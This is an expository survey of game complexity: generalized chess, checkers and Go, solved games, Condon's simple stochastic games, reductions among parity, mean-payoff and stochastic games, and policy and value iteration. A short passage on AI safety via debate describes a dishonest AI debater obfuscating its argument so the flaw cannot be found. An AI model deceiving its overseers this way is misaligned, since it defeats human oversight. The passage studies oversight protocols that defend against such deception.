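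A small change to the rules about long games can change a game's complexity class. Suppose checkers on an n × n board ends in a draw once each player has made n³ moves without a capture or an advance by an ordinary piece. A game can have at most about n³ captures and advances, so it lasts at most some multiple of n^6 moves. Fraenkel and colleagues proved that this version is PSPACE-complete, and James Storer proved the same for chess with a comparable rule. Othello is also PSPACE-complete, and its length is limited because every move except a pass fills a square.

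In Go, a *ko* is a shape in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever. The basic ko rule forbids only the immediate recapture, so with three kos on the board the players can still cycle through the same positions. This occasionally happens in professional games. The Chinese rules therefore include a stricter rule, *superko*, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board.

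Chess and checkers do not become easier to solve when repeating a position is banned, even though the ban forces every game to end. Robson proved in 1984 that, with the ban, both games are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need at most exponential memory, which contains EXPTIME. To tell which moves are legal, a player must then know every earlier position as well as the current one, and there may be exponentially many of them.

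Robson's method does not work for Go, and nobody has settled the complexity of Go with superko in the forty years since. Bläser and Czerner made the first progress in November 2026 with *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space*. They proved that deciding the winner is EXPSPACE-complete when the input contains both a board position and a small logical circuit that recognizes which positions have occurred before. The case where the input is just the board remains open.

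The EXPTIME and EXPSPACE results rule out polynomial-time algorithms outright. For Hex, Othello and the versions of chess and checkers with a draw rule, that conclusion depends on the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

### What this means for an ordinary board

These theorems describe how the work grows with n, so they do not apply to the standard eight-by-eight board, which has a fixed number of positions. In theory, a computer could play any game with a fixed number of positions perfectly in constant time by looking up each position in a table, as Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn's survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* notes about checkers.

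The theorems also concern arbitrary positions, and the hard ones might never arise in play. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could reach the chess positions in their proof from any reasonable start. Bläser and Czerner's Go positions, by contrast, can arise from legal play. Nobody knows how hard it is to decide who wins n-by-n checkers from its natural starting position.

The theorems rule out a method that handles every position and stays fast as the board grows, but a short program that plays ordinary chess perfectly may still exist. The best available evidence of how hard a particular board is comes from how much work it has taken to solve games of various sizes.

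Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if they know the value of its starting position, even if they have no policy that achieves it, as with the strategy-stealing proof for Hex. It is *weakly solved* if they also have a practical policy that secures this value from the start against any replies. It is *strongly solved* if they know the value and an optimal move for every position that legal play can reach.

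A weak solution can be far smaller than a strong one. A proof that a player can force at least a draw has to cover all of her opponent's moves but only one of her own at each turn. If every position offers b moves and the game lasts d moves, the proof covers about b^(d/2) lines of play instead of b^d. With 10 moves in each position and 58 moves in a game, that reduces 10^58 lines to 10^29. This reduction depends on finding the right move for her early in the search, so the programs that produce these proofs start from good guesses.

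### Solved games

Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10^12 positions on its standard board of seven columns and six rows. James Allen and Victor Allis solved it independently in 1988. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre, completing a line on move 41 against the best defence. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a complete table of wins, draws and losses, computed in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory.

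Böck's table takes up only 89.6 gigabytes, storing about 50 positions per byte, because it uses binary decision diagrams, which are compact flowcharts that describe whole sets of positions. But Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had proved that, under a natural way of encoding the board, these diagrams grow exponentially with the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They first worked backwards to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. Then they searched forwards from the start, through roughly 10^14 positions, until the relevant lines of play reached that database. The two searches together covered fewer than one in three million of the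 game's positions. The search was easier because checkers players must capture whenever they can, which quickly clears the board.

The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It halted in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001. By then computers had improved so much that computing the database for up to eight pieces took a month instead of the original seven years.

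Othello has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. He began with 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and used a strong Othello program to guess their values. He then picked 2,587 of these positions that would together prove the draw if the guesses were correct. Confirming those guesses meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required examining 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, one 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years, so he used a supercomputer. Much of the work went into positions where one side seemed to be far ahead, which a strong player would consider settled but which still had to be solved for the proof.

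The solutions of checkers and Othello are weak, meaning that they guarantee at least a draw but may miss a chance to win if the opponent blunders. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines a level between weak and strong that avoids this. It requires exact values and best moves only for positions that can arise when one player follows a fixed optimal policy and the other plays anything. For Connect Four, this covers about 1/9,000 as many positions as a strong solution. Takizawa used an existing strong solution to identify these positions, so the figure measures the size of the result rather than the work of finding it. He also solved six-by-six Othello at this level.

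The largest Go boards solved so far are still tiny. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, October 2026) gives the newest results, for boards of up to 30 points. Superko is a serious obstacle in practice as well as in theory. A program normally stores the value of each position and reuses it when a different line of play reaches the same position, but under superko a winning move in one line may be illegal in the other. One earlier program solved the four-by-four board in 3.3 seconds under the basic ko rule but took 1.1 hours under a form of superko.

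Kharma and Schintke proved that a stored win often remains valid after a different history. The main condition is that no board the winner needs to create has already occurred. A quick test based on this theorem let their program solve the five-by-five board in 16 minutes on six threads, while the previous best had taken 5.25 hours with six processes. They also found that the choice of rule can change a game's value. On the four-by-seven board, Black wins all 28 points under the basic ko rule but only by 12 under superko.

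Go on the full 19-by-19 board, which has 361 points, is nowhere near solved. Chess, with between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, is also unsolved. When researchers solved checkers and Othello, the power of ten for the number of positions searched was about two thirds of that for the total. If the same ratio held for chess, a proof would require searching about 10^30 positions, nearly a trillion times as many as for Othello. This estimate extrapolates from only two games, and a better method could change it. Programs that beat every human at chess and Go do not contain such a proof, and trained Go programs have weaknesses that opponents can exploit.

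### Games before a fast judge

In the formula game, two powerful players can settle a hard question for a judge who only checks a formula. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that, for every problem in PSPACE, some form of debate lets a judge decide reliably after reading only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate.

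In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue about an answer that a human could not check alone, with the human picking the winner. With optimal play, a polynomial-time judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, though they call this only an analogy.

In a debate, an honest winning argument may exist but be infeasible to find. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side wins with polynomial work against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and humans make only a constant number of judgements. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check.

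*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. One debater splits the claim into parts, the other (the estimator) assigns probabilities to them, and the first must then find a wrong probability. An honest estimator wins on average with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but the method rejects correct arguments that depend on very small changes in those probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee from the average question to every question, with a similar restriction on the arguments.

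## Condon's simple stochastic games

Fast algorithms were hard to find for some games even though their input, unlike that of generalized chess, lists every position. The best known are *simple stochastic games*, which combine chance with an opponent. Anne Condon defined them in the late 1980s, and nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for them until November 2026.

In a simple stochastic game, a token moves around a directed graph. Two vertices, the *0-sink* and the *1-sink*, end the game. Every other vertex has two outgoing edges and belongs to the maximizer, the minimizer or a fair coin, which determines the edge the token follows. The maximizer wins if the token reaches the 1-sink, and the minimizer wins otherwise, including when play never ends. In *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), Condon asked how hard it is to decide whether the maximizer can win from a given start vertex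 with probability above 1/2.

The question came out of Condon's 1987 doctoral thesis, *Computational Models of Games*, which studied alternating machines that can also toss coins. Suppose that such a machine has only some multiple of log n bits of memory for an input of length n. It then has only polynomially many possible snapshots, few enough to list. Running the machine amounts to moving a token from snapshot to snapshot, with a player or a coin choosing the next one. Condon proved that simple stochastic games are complete for the problems that these machines can solve. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had already shown that alternating machines with this much memory and no coins solve exactly the problems in P. Coins therefore make the machines more powerful exactly when simple stochastic games lie outside P. The 2026 algorithm shows that the games are in P, so coins do not make the machines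 more powerful.

### A game with four vertices

In one small game, the maximizer owns x and the minimizer owns y. From either, the owner may move to coin a or coin b. Coin a leads to the 1-sink or to y, and coin b leads to the 0-sink or to x.

If she moves to a and he moves to b, a play that starts at x goes round the loop x, a, y, b until a coin ends it. She wins on the first toss with probability 1/2. If she doesn't, he moves to b, where the second toss ends the game in his favour or returns the token to x. She can therefore win on the first toss, the third, the fifth and so on, with total probability

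1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

The other pairs of positional policies give these probabilities of winning from x:

| | He moves from y to a | He moves from y to b |
|---|---|---|
| She moves from x to a | 1 | 2/3 |
| She moves from x to b | 0 | 0 |

If she always moves to b, the token keeps returning to x until it falls into the 0-sink. If both players always move to a, the token keeps returning to a until it reaches the 1-sink. So she should move to a and he should move to b, which gives x a value of 2/3 and y a value of 1/3. The answer to Condon's question is therefore yes from x and no from y.

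The values also follow from the value equations. If each letter stands for the value of its vertex, the equations are

x = max(a, b)
y = min(a, b)
a = (1 + y)/2
b = (0 + x)/2

and their solution is x = a = 2/3 and y = b = 1/3. Backward induction cannot find it, because there is no last vertex to start from: x depends on a, which depends on y, which depends on b, which depends on x again.

Knowing which coin is worth more would remove the difficulty. If b were at least as large as a, then x = b and y = a, so the last two equations would give b = b/2 = 0 and a = (1 + a)/2 = 1, which contradicts the assumption. So a is larger than b, and the equations become x = a, y = b, a = (1 + b)/2 and b = a/2, which are easy to solve. Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn proved in 2008 that the order of the coins' values is always enough to determine optimal policies. Trying every order takes time proportional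 to k! · n for a game with n vertices, k of them coins. This is fast for five coins, but 20 coins have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

Kalmár's method of building up the set of winning positions solves the game in linear time if there are no coins. If one of the players owns no vertices, the game is an MDP and a linear program solves it. A game is hard only if both players own vertices and there are many coins.

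### Short proofs for both answers

Condon proved that the question is in NP ∩ coNP. David Auger outlines the argument in the lecture slides *Simple Stochastic Games* (2013). The list of values serves as the proof, and the checker confirms that it satisfies the value equations. This works only if the equations have no other solution.

The equations can have more than one solution when play can go on forever. Suppose that the maximizer owns p and can move to q or to the 0-sink, while the minimizer owns q and can move to p or to the 1-sink. The equations for their values are p = max(q, 0) and q = min(p, 1), and they hold whenever p and q are the same number between 0 and 1. The true value of both vertices is 0, because the minimizer can always return the token to p and so keep it from ever reaching the 1-sink.

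Condon removed the extra solutions by giving every move a tiny chance of ending the game. Each edge becomes a chain of m coins. At each coin in the chain, heads sends the token straight to the edge's original destination and tails sends it to the next coin. After m tails in a row, it falls into the 0-sink. Each move now ends the game with probability at least ε = 2^(−m), so play stops sooner or later whatever the players do. If a maximizer's vertex u has edges to s and t, its equation becomes

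v(u) = (1 − ε) · max(v(s), v(t)),

with a minimum for the minimizer's vertices and an average for the coins. As in Shapley's discounted games, the right-hand sides form a contraction, here with factor 1 − ε, so the equations have exactly one solution.

The chains must not change whether the value exceeds 1/2. They can only lower the maximizer's chances, so a value of 1/2 or less cannot rise above 1/2. But a value just above 1/2 might fall to 1/2 or below, so m has to be large enough to prevent this.

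If a game has n vertices besides the sinks, any value above 1/2 exceeds it by at least 1/(2 · 4^n). Once both players fix positional policies, the winning probabilities solve a system of linear equations, one for each of the n vertices. (Vertices from which the token can no longer reach a sink have value 0 and are removed from the system.) Multiplying a coin vertex's equation by 2 gives 2v(u) − v(s) − v(t) = 0, which has integer coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 4. For a player's vertex, they add up to at most 2. By Cramer's rule, each solution is a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the coefficients, and the absolute value of this determinant is at most the product of these row totals. Every value is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most 4^n, which gives the bound.

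The chains reduce her chance of winning by much less than that if m is a little more than 3n. From any vertex that has a path to a sink, the token reaches a sink within n moves with probability at least 2^(−n), because at most n coins have to fall the right way. The token therefore takes at most n · 2^n moves on average to reach a sink or a region it cannot leave. The chance that a chain ends the game during those moves is at most ε · n · 2^n. With m = 3n + log₂ n + 2, rounded up, this is at most 1/(4 · 4^n), half of the smallest possible gap. For n = 100, each chain has 309 coins and the 200 edges need about 62,000 in all, which is a large but polynomial increase.

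Anyone can now prove either answer by listing a number for every vertex of the new game. Numbers that satisfy the equations must be the true values, and the one at the start vertex gives the answer. The numbers are short enough to write down, since a denominator of at most 4^N takes about 2N binary digits. The four-vertex game always halts without any chains, so its list is 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, and checking it takes four small calculations.

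A positional policy can serve as the proof instead. For a "yes", the proof is a good policy for the maximizer. With that policy fixed, the minimizer faces an MDP, so the checker can use a linear program to find the minimizer's best reply and confirm that the maximizer still wins with probability above 1/2. A good policy for the minimizer proves a "no" in the same way.

The bound on denominators also means that a fast method for the yes-or-no question could be used to compute exact values quickly. A new coin that leads either to the start vertex or to a vertex of value 1/4 has a value above 1/2 exactly when the start vertex has a value above 3/4. Other thresholds can be tested the same way, so repeated halving can narrow down the value. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 4^n are at least 16^(−n) apart, so about 4n questions are enough.

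### What NP ∩ coNP implies

Membership in NP ∩ coNP is strong evidence that a problem is not NP-hard. If simple stochastic games were NP-hard, any logical formula could be quickly translated into a game whose answer is "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula would become a game with the answer "no", and the short proof of that answer would also prove the formula unsatisfiable. Every problem in NP would likewise have short proofs of its "no" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Few complexity theorists believe that, though nobody has ruled it out.

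But a short proof may be hard to find, and Condon's theorem doesn't show which of the exponentially many positional policies to write down. There was some reason to hope for a polynomial-time algorithm, because other problems in NP ∩ coNP turned out to have one. Linear programming was shown to have one in 1979. Zwick and Paterson (1996), in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, compared the status of a closely related game with that of testing whether a number is prime, which was also in NP ∩ coNP with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002. However, factoring a large number can also be stated as a yes-or-no question with short proofs for either answer, and RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard.

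The list of values also puts the question in a smaller class, UP ∩ coUP. UP contains the problems in NP for which every "yes" has exactly one valid proof of some fixed form, and coUP contains those for which every "no" does. A game with chains has only one list of values, so the list meets this requirement. A policy would not, because several policies may be equally good.

Finding the values, rather than answering a yes-or-no question about them, is a search problem that always has a solution. It belongs to PLS, the class of problems that step-by-step improvement solves, because switching to better moves never cycles. It also belongs to PPAD, the class for finding equilibria. Both classes contain UEOPL, short for "unique end of potential line", where the search follows a single path to the solution and some measure of progress rises at every step. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$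 Contractions* credits Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues with placing monotone contractions in UEOPL in 2025. A contraction is monotone if raising an input never lowers an output, which is true of the value equations of a game with chains. The path may still be exponentially long, so membership in UEOPL doesn't give a fast algorithm either.

All these classifications are still correct, but the 2026 algorithm supersedes them by putting the yes-or-no question in P, which lies inside UP ∩ coUP.

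### From parity games to coin tosses

Several games with no randomness reduce to Condon's game. In a *parity game*, two players move a token around a graph forever, and every vertex has a whole number. The first player wins if the highest number the token visits infinitely often is even, and the second player wins if it is odd. In a *mean-payoff game*, every edge has a weight, and one player tries to maximize the long-run average of the weights along the token's path while the other tries to minimize it. As in Gillette's games, both players have optimal positional policies. If they use them, the token eventually repeats a single cycle, and the payoff is the average weight on that cycle.

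A parity game with n vertices becomes a mean-payoff game if each edge leaving a vertex with number k gets the weight (−n)^k. On a cycle whose highest number is k, the vertices with that number contribute at least n^k in size, positive if k is even and negative if k is odd. There are at most n − 1 vertices with lower numbers, and each contributes at most n^(k−1) in size, too little to change the sign of the total. So the first player wins the parity game exactly when the mean payoff is positive. For example, on a three-vertex cycle with the numbers 1, 1 and 2, the weights are −3, −3 and 9. Their average is 1, which matches the first player's win in the parity game, where the highest number, 2, is even.

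Zwick and Paterson supplied the other two steps. They replaced the long-run average with a discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it stays on the same scale as the weights. If no weight exceeds W in size, this changes the value by at most 2n(1 − γ)W. A mean payoff is the total weight of a cycle divided by its length, so its denominator is at most n, and two different payoffs are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart. With

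γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W),

the error is less than half of that gap, and rounding gives the exact mean payoff. For the three-vertex cycle, W is 9 and γ is 971/972.

The last step replaces payments with chances of winning. First, shift and scale the weights to lie between 0 and 1, so that −9 becomes 0, 9 becomes 1 and −3 becomes 1/3. Then replace each edge of weight w with a random vertex that sends the token

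- to the edge's original destination with probability γ,
- to the 1-sink with probability (1 − γ)w,
- to the 0-sink with probability (1 − γ)(1 − w).

An edge from s to t is now worth (1 − γ)w + γ · v(t), as in the discounted game, so the two games have the same value equations and therefore the same values. In the example, an edge of weight −3 sends the token onwards with probability 971/972. Otherwise, the maximizer wins with probability 1/3. Over the whole cycle, she wins with probability about 0.555. This is above 1/2, the probability that corresponds to a mean payoff of zero, so her win in the parity game becomes a "yes" to Condon's question.

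Condon's definition allows only fair coins, but these can simulate other probabilities. Two coins give a probability of 1/3 if one of the four outcomes counts as a success, two count as failures and the last means tossing both again. The number of vertices in Condon's construction grew with the denominator of the probability, whereas Zwick and Paterson needed only a few for each of the denominator's binary digits. This matters because the weights (−n)^k make the denominators very large. With 20 vertices and numbers up to 10, the denominator 4n³W is about 3 × 10^17, which has only 59 binary digits.

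Zwick and Paterson believed that mean-payoff games were strictly easier than simple stochastic games and conjectured that they were in P. Their algorithm took time proportional to n³ · W times the number of edges, which is fast when the weights are small. Vladimir Gurvich, Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan had claimed a polynomial-time algorithm at the end of their 1988 paper on mean-payoff games, but Karzanov later told Zwick and Paterson that the claim was a mistake. Another published method, by Dmitrii Lozovanu, fails on a graph with four vertices.

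*Algorithms for Parity Games* calls parity games the least difficult of a series of such games in NP ∩ coNP, and so the most natural to attack. In 2017, Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm for them, the first for any game in the series. The result does not extend to mean-payoff or simple stochastic games, because the reductions only turn the easier problems into the harder ones.

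### Equivalent games

Adding chance to parity and mean-payoff games removes these differences in difficulty. In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that simple stochastic games, including those with arbitrary payoffs at the terminal vertices, are equivalent to the turn-based stochastic versions of parity, mean-payoff and discounted games. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these families could therefore be used as a subroutine to solve all the others in polynomial time. Computing the values of these games is also equivalent to computing optimal policies.

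Gurvich and Miltersen had proved part of this a year earlier. A simple stochastic game becomes a stochastic mean-payoff game if the token stays at the 1-sink forever, collecting 1 per move, and every other payment is 0. The long-run average is then 1 if the token reaches the 1-sink and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of winning. For the other direction, they used a discount factor close enough to 1 to preserve the optimal policies, then applied Zwick and Paterson's last step to moves with random outcomes.

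Mean-payoff games with small weights are easy without chance, but their theorem implies that small weights don't help once chance is involved, which they thought might be slightly surprising. The translated game uses only payments of 0 and 1, yet it is as hard as the general case. Coins can produce exponentially small probabilities, which cause the same trouble as exponentially large weights. A discount factor γ well below 1 does help. Michael Littman showed in 1996 that discounted games can be solved in time polynomial in the number of positions and 1/(1 − γ), even if the payoffs and probabilities have many digits.

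Until recently, the only known way to turn a stochastic parity game into a simple stochastic game went through mean-payoff and discounted games. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, do it in one step. Each time the token reaches a vertex, it has a small chance of jumping to the winning sink if the vertex's number is even, or to the losing sink if it is odd. In their version of the game, the lowest number decides the winner, so the chance of a jump is much larger at vertices with lower numbers.

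The chances have to meet two conditions. They must be so small that the token nearly always settles into the part of the graph where it would have stayed forever before it jumps. And once it has settled there, the lowest number must outweigh all the others together, even if the token visits it rarely. Berthon and colleagues show that if two pairs of positional policies give different winning probabilities in the original game, those probabilities differ by more than

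1/((n!)² · M^(2n²)),

where M is the largest denominator of any probability in the game. If the jumps distort the probabilities by much less than this, every optimal policy in the new game is also optimal in the old one.

Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nathanaël Fijalkow had already used the same construction for parity games without chance. They conjectured that a version for stochastic games existed, but their probabilities were too large for stochastic games. In the version that works, the largest chance of a jump for 10 vertices and fair coins is about 10^(−77), and the chance shrinks by a similar factor for each higher number. These probabilities take polynomially many digits to write down, so the reduction runs in polynomial time, but Berthon and colleagues doubt that it will be efficient in practice.

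### Why so many problems depended on this one

A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would also solve many problems that do not look like games. One is checking whether a program satisfies a specification written in the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can express requirements such as "every request eventually receives an answer". This check can be treated as a game in which one player claims that the program meets the requirement and chooses the evidence, while the other looks for a counterexample. Because the program may run forever, the game is a parity game, and checking the specification is equivalent to solving parity games.

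*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* lists several problems equivalent to mean-payoff games. In an energy game, a player must keep a battery from ever running out. Tropical linear feasibility is the problem of deciding whether a system of inequalities has a solution when maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Zwick and Paterson gave an example from computer systems. A machine with several internal states receives a stream of requests, and changing state and serving a request each have a cost. The lowest average cost the machine can guarantee against the worst possible stream is the value of a mean-payoff game.

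Other reductions go from simple stochastic games to more general problems. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, by Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, reduces them to an extension of linear programming that can also require a matrix of unknowns to be positive semidefinite. For a two-by-two matrix with S and T on the diagonal and U in the other two places, this means that S and T are not negative and that U² ≤ S · T. The feasibility problem is to decide whether any numbers meet all the requirements.

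In a game that always halts, the start vertex has a value of at least r exactly when some list of numbers gives it at least r and satisfies

- v(u) ≤ max(v(s), v(t)) at the maximizer's vertices,
- v(u) ≤ v(s) and v(u) ≤ v(t) at the minimizer's vertices,
- v(u) ≤ (v(s) + v(t))/2 at the coins,

with at most 0 at the 0-sink and at most 1 at the 1-sink. Only the maximizer's condition is not linear. Treating the values as exponents gets around this. Let U, S and T be B^v(u), B^v(s) and B^v(t) for a very large number B. The maximizer's condition then becomes almost the same as U ≤ S + T, because the larger of two such powers dwarfs the smaller unless the exponents are nearly equal. The coin's condition becomes exactly U² ≤ S · T, which a two-by-two matrix can express. A polynomial-time test for semidefinite feasibility would therefore have solved simple stochastic games too.

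Showing that simple stochastic games are easy does not show that the problems they reduce to are easy. The 2026 algorithm removes only one reason for thinking semidefinite feasibility is hard, and how hard it is remains open.

The same applies to hardness results based on Condon's game. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (October 2026) studies MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain limits, so the player prepares for the worst case. It proves that several questions about them are "SSG-hard", meaning at least as hard as simple stochastic games, and presents these as the first lower bounds for such models. When the paper appeared, this was a reason to doubt that a fast algorithm existed. The theorems still hold, but they no longer give a reason for doubt, because simple stochastic games are in P.

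Rudich, Rudich and Rue (2024) note in *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games* that most of the many algorithms for these games are fast in practice. The algorithms lacked a guarantee for every game, however. Condon examined several candidates in a 1993 paper and found that some could give wrong answers. The guarantees improved quickly in 2026. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm. The quasipolynomial algorithm soon improved on its bound.

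## Methods that improve a policy step by step

Until November 2026, most algorithms for simple stochastic games started with a guess and improved it in rounds. Value iteration improves an estimate of each position's value, and policy iteration improves a policy. Both work well on most games, but each can take exponentially many rounds on games designed to slow it down.

### Value iteration

Value iteration applies the operation T from Shapley's proof again and again, so the results of each round become the next guess at the values. In the four-vertex game with the values 2/3 and 1/3, starting from 0 at all four vertices gives these numbers:

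| Round | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

After k rounds, each number is the maximizer's chance of winning within k moves. The estimate for x is 1/2 after two rounds, 5/8 after six and 21/32 after ten, so its error shrinks by a factor of four every four rounds. The estimate comes within one millionth of 2/3 after 38 rounds but never reaches it. The right moves are already visible after the first round, when a is worth more than b, but nothing at that stage guarantees that this order will hold.

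In a discounted game, T is a contraction with factor γ, so the error after k rounds is at most γ^k times the initial error. If the initial error is 1, reducing it to one millionth takes at most 132 rounds when γ = 0.9. When γ = 1 − 2^(−50), the bound is about 1.6 × 10^16 rounds, or half a year at a billion rounds per second, even though writing down this γ takes only about 50 binary digits. In some games, all of these rounds are necessary. For example, if a player stays at a single position forever and collects 1 − γ per move, the value is 1 and the error after k rounds is exactly γ^k.

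Without discounting, value iteration can be slow even on a game that is just a row of fair coins. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen analyse such a game with r coins, which closely resembles an earlier example of Condon's. Heads moves the token to the next coin and tails sends it back to the start, so the maximizer wins once r heads come up in a row. This eventually happens with probability 1, so every coin has value 1, but it takes 2^(r+1) − 2 tosses on average. For r = 20, that is about two million tosses, and after 1,000 rounds of value iteration the estimate for the starting coin is still below 0.0005. A program that stopped once no estimate changed by more than one millionth would run for only 20 rounds and return a value of about 0.000001 for that coin.

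### Policy iteration

Policy iteration computes the exact values of a policy in every round, so a row of coins does not slow it down. Ronald Howard introduced it for MDPs, and Hoffman and Karp published the two-player version in 1966. In each round of their version, the minimizer plays a best reply to the maximizer's policy, and the maximizer then switches to moves that look better.

Suppose her first policy in the four-vertex game is to move from x to b. His best reply is to move from y to b, which makes x, y and b worth 0 and a worth 1/2, so she switches her move from b to a. His best reply is still to move to b, and the values are now 2/3 for x and a and 1/3 for y and b. No switch looks better, so the method stops with the exact values after two rounds.

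The switch looked better under the old policy's values, and if the game always ends, it is still better when she adopts it for good. Suppose her old policy guarantees her v(s) from each vertex s, and at some vertex u another move leads to a vertex with a larger v. If she uses the new move only on her first visit to u and then returns to the old policy, she does better from u and no worse from anywhere else. For the same reason, she does at least as well if she uses the new move on her first two visits, then on her first three, and so on. Because the game always ends, the result of using it on the first k visits approaches the result of using it forever as k grows. Her opponent can't undo the gain by changing his replies, because v already assumes that he replies as well as he can. The same argument covers switches at several vertices at once.

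The values therefore never fall, and at least one rises in every round, so no policy repeats. Since there are finitely many positional policies, the method must stop. When it stops, no move beats the current one at any vertex, so the values satisfy the value equations and the policy is optimal.

If play can go on forever, she must also keep her old move wherever a switch would not raise the value. Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki (2021) prove in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* that, with this precaution, every known method of this type is correct without Condon's chains of coins. Avoiding the chains is useful in practice because they make the game much larger.

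Other shortcuts fail, including some of the published algorithms that Condon examined in her 1993 paper. One shortcut skips the best reply and lets both players switch at once to whatever looks better. This finds the optimal policies in a single round from any start in the four-vertex game, but in other games the two policies can cycle forever, because one player's switch may remove the reason for the other's.

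Gimbert and Horn (2009), in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices*, list three algorithms from Condon's paper that do work. One is policy iteration, and another is a form of value iteration that solves a linear program in each round. The third expresses the whole game as a single optimization problem. For the four-vertex game, the task is to minimize

(x − a)(x − b) + (a − y)(b − y)

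subject to x ≥ a, x ≥ b, y ≤ a, y ≤ b, a = (1 + y)/2 and b = x/2. Neither product can be negative, and both are zero only if x equals the larger of a and b and y equals the smaller. So the minimum is 0, at the true values. Unlike the linear objective for two players, this one can be written down without knowing an optimal move. But it is quadratic and not convex, and minimizing such functions is NP-hard in general.

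### Policies that count in binary

When the maximizer has n vertices with two moves each and switches every move she can improve in each round, policy iteration takes at most about 2^n/n rounds. For n = 100, that is more than 10^28. For a long time, nobody knew whether any game came close to such a bound.

Melekopoglou and Condon gave a partial answer in 1990 by finding MDPs that need exponentially many rounds if the player changes her move at only one position per round. *Analysis of Lower Bounds for Simple Policy Iteration* (Consul, Dedhia and colleagues, 2019) extended this to N positions with k moves each, where one order of switching takes about (3 + k) · 2^(N/2 − 3) rounds. With 100 positions and two moves at each, that is about 7 × 10^14 rounds. Howard's rule, which switches to the best-looking move at every position at once, took longer to analyze.

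Oliver Friedmann's *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm* (2009) proved that policy iteration with Howard's rule can take exponentially many rounds to solve a parity game. In his games, policy iteration counts in binary. Each bit is represented by a small cycle on which both players own a vertex. The bit is 1 if the policy of the player being improved keeps the token in the cycle, which is then called closed, and 0 if her policy sends the token elsewhere. Her opponent would lose if the token went round a closed cycle forever, so he has to leave it by an exit that is good for her. An optimal policy closes every cycle, so Howard's rule reaches one only when every bit is 1.

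The delay comes from a row of vertices called the deceleration lane, which *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2015) describes as hiding the sensible improvements. In each round, the lane provides a slightly better target than before, so at an open cycle, switching to that target looks better than closing the cycle. The cycles for lower bits have fewer edges into the lane, so they run out of new targets sooner and close first. When a cycle closes, the values change so that leaving all the lower cycles looks best again, which returns the lower bits to 0 and restarts the lane.

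With four bits, for example, the policy goes from 0111 to 1000 after several rounds, although switching the first bit alone would have given 1111. The counter passes through every combination of bits in this way. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms*, Friedmann (2011) reduced the number of vertices to a fixed multiple of the number of bits. A game with 50 bits therefore has at most a few thousand edges, up to a constant factor, but needs on the order of 10^15 rounds. He also showed that the standard reductions carry the lower bound over to mean-payoff, discounted and simple stochastic games.

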